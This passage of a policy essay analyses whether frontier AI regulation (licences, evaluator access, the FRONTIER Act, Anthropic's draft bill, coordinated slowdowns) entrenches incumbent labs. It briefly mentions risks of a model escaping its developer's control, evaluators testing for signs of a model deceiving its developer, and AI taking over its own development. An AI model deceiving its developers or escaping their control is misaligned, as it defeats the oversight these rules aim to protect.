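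Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that companies just behind the leaders limit how long a leader can charge high prices for any particular capability. Large improvements in a model take enormous increases in compute, so a slightly worse model can be far cheaper. DeepSeek-V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4 and cost about a twentieth as much to train, although its $5 million figure leaves out earlier research. A $2 million compliance bill would matter most to companies just behind the leaders, if the law covered them.

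## Licences, release approval and access to evaluators

If the rules require only a safety framework, tests and an audit, any developer that can pay for them can enter the market. If the rules require permission, the regulator can refuse an applicant however much it is willing to spend. In the Cournot model, a compliance cost reduces the number of firms a market can support. A regulator that issues licences can set that number directly.

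Getting permission also takes time and adds risk. If a finished model cost $1 billion and has a one in five chance of being refused by the regulator, it has to earn $1.25 billion when approved for the developer to break even on average.

### What a 90-day review costs

Suppose a leading lab finishes a model on day 0, and a follower finishes an equally good one on day 120. On day 360 another company releases a much better model, and both models stop selling. The leader earns $10 million a day while it is alone on the market. Once the follower enters the market, each earns $4 million a day.

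| | Leader's sales | Follower's sales |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $2.16 billion | $960 million |
| Both wait 90 days | $1.8 billion | $600 million |
| Leader waits 30 days, follower waits 150 | $2.76 billion | $360 million |
| Only the leader waits 90 days | $1.26 billion | $960 million |

The same wait for review costs each company $360 million, which is 17 percent of the leader's sales but 38 percent of the follower's. If the follower's model cost $700 million to build, the wait turns a $260 million profit into a $100 million loss, and the follower would do better not to start. The $360 million is about a hundred times the yearly compliance cost of $3.4 million estimated earlier for a well-funded challenger.

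Unequal waits are worse for the follower. In the third row, the leader earns $600 million more than it would with no review, because the follower's long wait gives the leader more time alone in the market. An incumbent could get a faster review without favoritism, for example because its new model resembles one the reviewers already know.

But a review that covers only the leader cuts its lead from 120 days to 30, and would eliminate a lead of less than 90 days. So when leads last only a few months, the leader's advantage depends heavily on whether the follower has to go through the review too.

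The example assumes that the better model arrives on day 360 whatever happens. If the review also held that model back by 90 days, both companies would sell for as long as they would without a review, only later. That might happen if one regulator reviewed every lab near the frontier, but it is less likely if a foreign lab can release without approval.

### The FRONTIER Act

Neither of the two main federal proposals of 2026 would make developers wait for approval before a release. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues. In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee with its original wording, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

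The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts developers in three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
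- A "very large" developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that this tier contains about five companies.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and write rules for licensing evaluators. That makes the cost harder to predict than under New York's law, where developers choose their own standards. The department could later raise the size thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers as computing gets cheaper, but the department could not extend the rules to an efficient lab whose best models stay below 10^26 operations.

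Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. Operating without them carries a fine of $10,000 a day. But the statement covers little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing one.

The bill's emergency section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model posed a present or impending risk of a catastrophe. The bill uses California's thresholds for a catastrophe, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A model could be off the market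 for 135 days before the first renewal, more than a third of its selling life in the example above. An incumbent would probably have other models to sell in the meantime, but a challenger might not.

The developer could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

This is a strong power, but the government has already stopped a model without it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. LawAI, a legal research institute, called this a de facto licensing regime. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary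 would have to give written reasons for a final order and publish the order, with some redactions. Challengers could benefit from these limits more than incumbents, since a company with few connections in Washington has more to fear from unwritten powers.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft never mentions the company. But *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it.

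Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable, meet the same thresholds for casualties and damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

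| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Size at which regular outside evaluation begins | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | $500 million in revenue |
| Who can evaluate | Organizations that Commerce has licensed | Organizations that register and certify themselves |
| Frequency | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
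| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |

A challenger with $600 million in yearly revenue that spends $1 billion a year on AI would need an evaluator about twice a year under Anthropic's draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a yearly audit, but the auditor would not need a licence and would only check whether the company was following its own framework. On this point, the incumbent's draft puts more duties on mid-sized rivals than the Act does.

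But evaluations under Anthropic's draft might be cheap. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators without standards would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That is a serious safety objection, but it also means that a challenger could easily find an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act's licences should improve the quality of evaluations but reduce the number of evaluators.

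Hashim also argues that Anthropic's draft makes dangerous models too hard to block. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer. These protections would apply to challengers as well as to Anthropic, so they wouldn't entrench anyone, whatever their effect on safety.

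*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said a revised draft would make clearer that states could help set standards for evaluators, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage threshold. He defended making the government prove its case in court, but agreed that the burden should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. A state role in setting standards could improve the evaluators, but it could also mean that a challenger had to find an evaluator acceptable to several states.

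An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to requiring permission. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that developers would have to disclose information about their systems to the government before putting them on the market. If officials could keep declaring a disclosure incomplete, they could delay a release indefinitely without refusing it.

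### The airline regulator that kept newcomers out

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest American example of licensing that closed an industry to new entrants. In 1938 Congress guaranteed certificates to the sixteen existing trunk airlines, which flew the main routes between large cities. The board approved no new trunk airline in the next forty years. A 1975 Senate subcommittee report, *Civil Aeronautics Board Practices and Procedures*, found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. By then mergers had reduced the sixteen trunk airlines to ten.

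In the 1940s the board began certifying local airlines to serve smaller towns, and it let other companies fly charters, so the claim is wrong if it means that no new airline entered the industry. But for many years the board kept the local airlines from competing with the trunk airlines on their main routes.

The board could also keep an airline out of a market by delaying its decision. World Airways applied in 1967 to fly coast to coast at low fares. The board held the application for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence had become stale.

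Airlines that flew only within one state did not need the board's permission, so their fares suggest what the rule cost passengers. Levine (1965), in *Is Regulation Necessary?*, reported a fare of $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, where an unregulated airline competed, and $24.65 between Boston and Washington, where none did. The second route is only about 60 miles longer. California's good flying weather and heavy traffic may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

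The board licensed a new airline only if the "public convenience and necessity" required it, and existing airlines could argue at hearings that it wasn't needed. From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that Amodei wants to imitate, regulated safety separately. After Congress began phasing out the necessity test in 1978, new airlines still had to pass the FAA's safety checks, and dozens entered within a few years. Many later failed or merged, but their entry shows that a demanding safety licence can leave a market open if the regulator considers only whether the applicant is safe, not whether the public needs another company.

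The FRONTIER Act would require licensed evaluators to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it does not specify how to count those benefits. If evaluators count everything useful a model can do, a challenger's model that matches one already on sale would score as well as the incumbent's. If they count only what it adds to the models customers can already buy, its benefits would be close to zero, and the test would start to resemble the airline board's. Commerce could settle this in its rules by telling evaluators to ignore what competitors already offer.

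### Who evaluates a challenger

A developer that needs an evaluation must find an evaluator with time to do it. Few people can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons or shows signs of deceiving its developer, and the leading labs have already arranged access to several of the best-known evaluation groups.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of Anthropic employees. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

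OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR is on both lists. Evaluators who work more closely with the leading labs can each serve fewer companies. An organization can run the same test on ten companies' models, but a person who works inside Anthropic can't easily work inside each of its rivals too. A challenger may also be reluctant to show its training methods to someone who spent the previous month at a competitor.

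Developers do not currently need an embedded evaluator to release a model in the United States, so these arrangements do not shut anyone out. They might if a law required embedded evaluators before the supply had grown. Something similar reportedly happened in 1906, when the Department of Agriculture refused inspectors to some small packers.

Higher prices would eventually attract more evaluators but could make the problem worse until then. In the earlier example, each day the follower waits costs it $4 million in sales and brings the leader an extra $6 million, because the leader earns $10 million instead of $4 million. The leader could therefore outbid the follower for an evaluator's time even if it had no use for the evaluator. Gilbert and Newbery made a similar argument about patents in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), showing that a monopolist may buy a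 patent simply to keep it from a rival. Antitrust law might punish a lab that did this openly, but a case would be harder to prove against a lab that just ordered more evaluations than it needed.

Evaluators that do not charge labs need another way to choose which ones to work with. METR, for example, long declined payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. A nonprofit with limited staff has good reason to study the most capable models first, since they may be the most dangerous, and those models usually belong to incumbents.

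The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the shortage. The duty to retain a licensed evaluator starts a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. That year begins for all of the roughly five companies in the top tier, even if the evaluator can take only one of them. A developer that grows into the tier later gets 90 days to find an evaluator, and the bill makes no exception if none has room. The penalty is up to $1 million a day, so three months without an evaluator could cost about $90 million, although the company could go on selling its models.

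Evaluators might also prefer familiar clients. Under the bill, an evaluator loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended a proper fix. That gives evaluators a reason to be careful, but it may also make them wary of a challenger that uses unusual training methods or has a short safety record.

Other parts of the bill would make evaluators easier to find. A licensed evaluator could subcontract specialized work, so a small group with expertise in an area such as biological weapons could contribute without running a whole assessment. Evaluators would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which should make the business easier to enter but would give them less reason to be thorough. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of licensed evaluators and whether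 they could meet demand.

### Paying for reviews and sharing them out

Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the US. Its reviews would be voluntary at first, so a challenger could skip them. If they later became compulsory, the same tests would work like a licence. A challenger should therefore care how the body treats newcomers even while participation is voluntary.

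Funding such a body need not be a burden on small developers if fees are proportional to revenue, which is one way New York could divide its own charges. At The Future Society's highest estimate for outside tests, testing fifty models a year would cost about €20 million. If the companies sharing that bill had $200 billion in combined revenue, a challenger with $50 million would pay about €5,000. The incumbents would then supply nearly all of the money, which is a good reason for the law to fix the fee so that they cannot threaten to withhold it. (The FRONTIER Act lets the department charge enough to cover the cost of registration, but does not divide the bill by revenue.)

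Taxpayers could pay instead, as they did for meat inspection. Public funding would stop leading labs from outbidding challengers, because labs could no longer buy evaluators' time. It would also make the system depend on yearly budgets, and budget cuts would lengthen the queue. Neither kind of funding would immediately increase the number of experts.

While evaluators are scarce, the order of the queue matters at least as much as the price of a review. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 days per model. A leader submits three models on Monday and a challenger submits one on Tuesday. If the reviewer takes them in order, the challenger waits 120 days for its result. If every company in line gets one review before any gets a second, the challenger waits 60 days and the leader waits 120 days for its last result instead of 90. This rule costs almost nothing and seems fair, though a regulator would need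 to make exceptions for urgent safety problems.

Mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's review, would also save challengers time. If three authorities would otherwise conduct 90-day reviews one after another, accepting a single review cuts the wait from 270 days to 90. But if the authorities set different standards, developers will go to the easiest one. Bullock has the same worry about evaluators, on a smaller scale. Mutual recognition therefore works best once the authorities have agreed on a minimum test.

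Deadlines are the most obvious answer to delay, but they are also the hardest to get right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan in which the government would have to test each model before release but could not block it. If the tests ran late, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect a challenger from the kind of treatment World Airways got, but an understaffed tester would let models through unexamined.

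Drug regulation offers some evidence on how deadlines affect safety. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. In return, the agency tries to decide by set dates. Reviews became much faster, and a small company can get the fee waived for its first application. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, rushed reviewers made worse decisions, even though a missed deadline did not mean automatic approval.

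Under FINRA's milder rule, a new broker that has waited 180 days for a decision on its application can ask FINRA's board to order one. An AI regulator could go further and let a developer whose review is late sell to a limited number of customers until the review is finished. A challenger would have some income while it waited, and a dangerous model would reach fewer people than under a full release. This would not work for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back the weights once people have downloaded them.

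## Who writes the rules, and agreements to slow down

A few words in a statute can determine whether a licensing test keeps out unsafe models or just new competitors, and the companies that will take the test lobby over those words. They can harm the public through exclusion, by pushing for strict rules that their rivals will struggle to meet, or through dilution, by pushing for rules too weak to protect anyone. The large packers did some of each in 1906, when they wanted the law to cover their uninspected competitors but fought the Senate's sanitary rules. Critics who compare the labs with the packers mostly have exclusion in mind. Dilution does not normally entrench incumbents, because challengers can also meet a weak rule at little cost.

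### What the capture studies found

Experts on American AI policy have worried more about the rules being diluted. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what companies wanted from policy, then showed the experts a list of ways to influence it and asked which mattered most.

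In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping what lawmakers think the problem is. For example, a company may warn that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or publish its own safety policy hoping that lawmakers will copy it. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time.

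Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect a market position. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with "billion-dollar training runs". The first reason is now out of date, while the second still applies to well-funded challengers but not to a small open-weight developer that a law failed to exempt.

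A former congressional staffer described a subtler kind of exclusion, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law, so they have little to change while their competitors have to catch up. New York did something like this when it made the labs' voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but they spoke before any state had passed a frontier AI law. Wei and colleagues did not choose them at random, and the list of mechanisms may have suggested answers to them. With so few interviews, only large differences in the counts are informative, such as 15 versus 3 rather than 10 versus 9.

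Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at news articles instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and revolving doors (officials taking industry jobs, or the reverse) to sponsoring conferences. Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and found 249 instances of them.

That total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had put together on regulation and capture, and averaged 3.2 instances each. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and averaged 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second.

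The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. And the count includes conduct that doesn't influence any rule, such as breaking copyright law or exaggerating what a product can do. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

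Their results on rhetoric are more useful. They sorted the arguments in the articles into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). All 11 are arguments for fewer, later or softer rules. This supports dilution, but it is weak evidence against exclusion, because a company that wanted to shut out its rivals would presumably talk about safety.

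### What the labs asked for

Companies' positions on actual bills also look more like attempts to dilute the rules, though Anthropic is a partial exception. The table summarizes what each company said or did publicly. Preemption means displacing state laws with a federal law on the same subject. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, is included as a proxy for the smaller developers it invests in.

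| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then leaned in favor | Endorsed it | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final law | Opposed the 2025 moratorium, later drafted partial preemption |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked that following federal or European rules count as compliance | Welcomed the final law | Asked for it in 2025 |
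| Google | Opposed it | No public endorsement | No public endorsement | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step once signed | Opposed it through the AI Alliance, a group it co-founded | In favor |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Liked its terms for startups, opposed states regulating development | Opposed it | In favor |

SB 1047 is evidence against the exclusion story. If strict rules protect incumbents, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill, but they fought it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a challenger, supported it. However, the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, so the incumbents could not have used it to burden small rivals. Their opposition to a law aimed at themselves is therefore little evidence of how they would view one aimed at others.

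In December 2026 Amodei gave his own account of that fight in a social media post. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the post in detail. Amodei had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral. He sketched several alternative designs for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. The letter asked California to drop a planned new agency and to penalize companies mainly after harm had occurred. Legislators made changes along these lines, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. The changes diluted the bill for every company it covered, though Anthropic could reasonably argue that a weaker law was better than none.

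Anthropic's later state lobbying comes closer to excluding competitors. According to the same post, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts after SB 53 passed, and Amodei believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law. Each new state law adds fixed costs, which are harder for a challenger to bear than for Anthropic. But those costs are small for any company large enough to be subject to the full duties.

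Export controls on chips are a better example of a policy that raises rivals' costs. In his June essay, Amodei lists them among the measures that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had supported. The controls make computing scarcer for Chinese labs, which publish most of the best open-weight models. Some critics of the December post argued that suppressing open models was Anthropic's real aim. The controls also have a national security purpose unrelated to Anthropic's sales, so the commercial benefit doesn't prove the motive.

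Political spending has mostly favored lighter rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws. It targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and had raised about $125 million by early 2026. (Birhane and colleagues also list Mark Zuckerberg as a founder, but Meta set up its own funds and had committed about $65 million to them.) Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Even if Anthropic meant its money to buy protection from competitors, its opponents had far more to spend.

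A lab that wanted a law to shut out its rivals would ask for low coverage thresholds, expensive duties regardless of revenue, and a licence that takes months to get. No lab has publicly asked for all of this. Anthropic has come closest, because Amodei wants a regulator that can stop a release, but the company has also supported revenue thresholds that exempt small companies.

### The leak of Anthropic's draft bill

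Anthropic's draft federal bill drew the opposite complaint from the one critics had been making for years. Safety advocates thought it was too weak.

Politico published the draft on Friday, 16 October 2026, citing three anonymous people who knew of the effort. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented proposals the company had advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By Monday, Hashim was arguing that the draft could forestall stronger regulation and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

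Preemption was a large part of the dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have displaced some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the state laws Anthropic had supported. It would not have displaced state laws on child safety or civil rights. The company said the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

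Cimino said in a statement for Anthropic that congressional offices had wanted to see how the company's proposals would look as a bill. He said the text went to a small number of offices and left out some things Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for, and that a weak first offer makes a strong law less likely. He seems right, since legislators rarely pass a stricter law than the one the most safety-minded company in the industry proposed.

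In the December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes of packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, for which he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October. If Amodei is right, the draft is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants than its critics assumed, but the company also gave Congress a text its own chief executive had not checked.

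The leaked draft is mainly evidence of dilution. Its court standard, which makes models hard to block, would protect every developer, and preemption would spare challengers the cost of following several state laws. Only the draft's coverage of mid-sized companies, which would need an evaluator sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, is evidence of exclusion.

### When the warning is also lobbying

Companies that oppose regulation have their own reasons to warn about capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these warnings, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz among others. They also cite Laura Adler's 2021 study of Boston's taxi trade, in which the idea that regulators served taxi owners helped justify deregulation that clearly benefited ride-hailing companies.

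The same could happen with AI. If legislators reject a testing law because it might help Anthropic, every developer that would have had to test its models saves money, including Meta, OpenAI and their challengers, but the public loses whatever protection the law would have given. Amodei has objected on X to the Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with capture, and capture with concentrated power, pointing out that many other people see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

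A self-interested argument can still be correct, whichever side makes it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that readers should be suspicious of Amodei because he has a large financial stake in AI. That is fair, but investors in open-weight startups have a financial stake in it too.

### How a joint slowdown could act as a cartel

Labs could also restrict competition without influencing any regulator, by agreeing among themselves to slow down, as Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He says coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

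That phrase explains both why a slowdown needs an agreement and why antitrust lawyers would worry about one. Suppose four labs each spend $20 billion a year on research. A lab that cuts its budget by a quarter saves $5 billion but loses $12 billion in sales to the three that don't, so no lab will cut alone. If all four cut together, each saves $5 billion without losing customers to the others. Customers wait longer for better models and have less reason to expect lower prices on the current ones. The agreement would save the labs the same amount whether they spent it on safety research or paid it to shareholders.

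The effect on challengers depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 10 points a year, while a challenger scores 90 and gains 15.

| Agreement | What happens to the 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| None | It closes after two years |
| Only the leader slows, to 8 points a year | It closes after about 17 months |
| No company may gain more than 8 points a year | It never closes |
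| No company may pass 110 until evaluators approve | It closes after 16 months, if approval takes at least that long |

A limit on how fast every company can advance would preserve the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A shared limit on how far companies can advance would hold back the leader first and give challengers time to catch up. An agreement that bound only the leaders would help challengers most, but the leaders would have little reason to keep to it, and it would do less for safety if the challengers soon had equally dangerous models.

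*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a broader principle of pacing the frontier. The effect on competition depends greatly on whether these limits apply to each company's rate of progress or to a level of capability that nobody may pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

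### The waiver, the lawsuit and the White House accord

American courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back output or new products, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

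Labs had worried about this well before September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes their fear that working with competitors would attract antitrust regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what was allowed. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated, verified pause in 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

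Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Praise from several executives for the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even harmless meetings about safety, which is the best argument for some kind of legal protection.

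Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. The respondents are not a representative sample of the profession, and the Chamber is a business lobby. Still, guidance would probably be enough for companies to exchange findings about dangerous behavior, but it would be a much weaker basis for an agreement to delay products.

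Labs don't need an antitrust waiver to lobby for a compulsory slowdown. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby the government together, even if they hope to hurt a rival. Companies that obey a limit set by Congress also haven't made an agreement with each other. So labs most need a waiver if they expect Congress to do nothing.

The White House accord of 29 September did not fill this gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this poses little danger of a cartel, because it doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and is closer to dilution. One expert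 in Wei and colleagues' study gave self-regulation in place of binding rules as an example of what captured policy might look like.

### Terms that would limit the damage

An antitrust waiver should let any frontier developer join the talks on the same terms as the founders. Otherwise the incumbents could share tests and warnings only with each other, then point to the poorer safety record of the outsiders who needed them. Open membership also requires public rules, because a challenger can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know the terms. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier models.

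Government officials should also supervise the talks and be able to overrule the participants. Practicing dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, and without active state supervision it ordered cheaper competitors who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had no antitrust immunity because it lacked that supervision. An industry body that decided which AI models were safe enough to sell could similarly keep cheap open-weight models off the market.

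Limiting the talks to safety information would keep labs from discussing prices, customers and release dates, but that would not be enough by itself. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to cooperate on pollution controls and share their patents. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay installing the equipment, and they settled without admitting it. Cooperation on safety can therefore delay safety improvements if no company has to fear that a rival will do better. Labs should stay free to adopt stronger safeguards than the group has agreed on, and the waiver should expire unless the government renews it.

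These terms are also a reasonable test for the bill from Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California). But the terms suit an agreement to share warnings better than an agreement to slow down. To check that its rivals are slowing down, a lab would need to know how much computing power they are using and when they plan to train their next models, the kind of information that helps a cartel police its members. The labs could instead report their plans separately to a public agency, which would set the limit and tell each company only whether the others were complying.

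## Safety with fewer frontier developers

If safety rules left two or three frontier developers where there would otherwise have been six or more, the loss of competition could itself make AI safer, because a lab with no close rival can spend an extra month testing a model without losing its customers. The American duties now in force probably cost too little to keep out well-funded challengers, but a licence requirement with long reviews might.

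### Time, money and inspectors

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains the value of extra time with a simple model by Joe Carlsmith. Each lab has a "safety range", meaning the highest capability it can handle safely. A lab about to exceed that range has to hold back, and competition makes this harder. Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If they need 12 months to learn how to control the next generation, and competition produces it in 8, the lab will exceed its safety range even if everyone there is careful.

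Less competition would also make the remaining labs more profitable. In the earlier Cournot example, an expensive rule that cut the market from five firms to three more than quadrupled each survivor's profit. Labs could spend some of that profit on safety, which can be expensive. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it uses during development. (eWeek expects this to raise the barrier to entry, but it isn't a fixed cost.) But a lab's owners don't have to spend extra profit on safety, so a law requiring the monitoring would be a more reliable way to get it.

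A smaller industry is easier to inspect. If every lab had six embedded evaluators, as Anthropic does, three labs would need 18 and ten labs would need 60. Thieves would also have fewer places to steal dangerous model weights from. If each lab has a 5 percent chance a year of having its weights stolen, and the risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one theft is 14 percent with three labs and 40 percent with ten. This assumes thieves wouldn't try harder at the labs that remained.

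### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument that having more developers increases the danger. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

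A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e, which measures how much a team minds losing, "enmity". Skill usually decides the race when μ is high, but a team can often win by cutting corners when μ is low.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. We can find the safety level they all choose in four steps.

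1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
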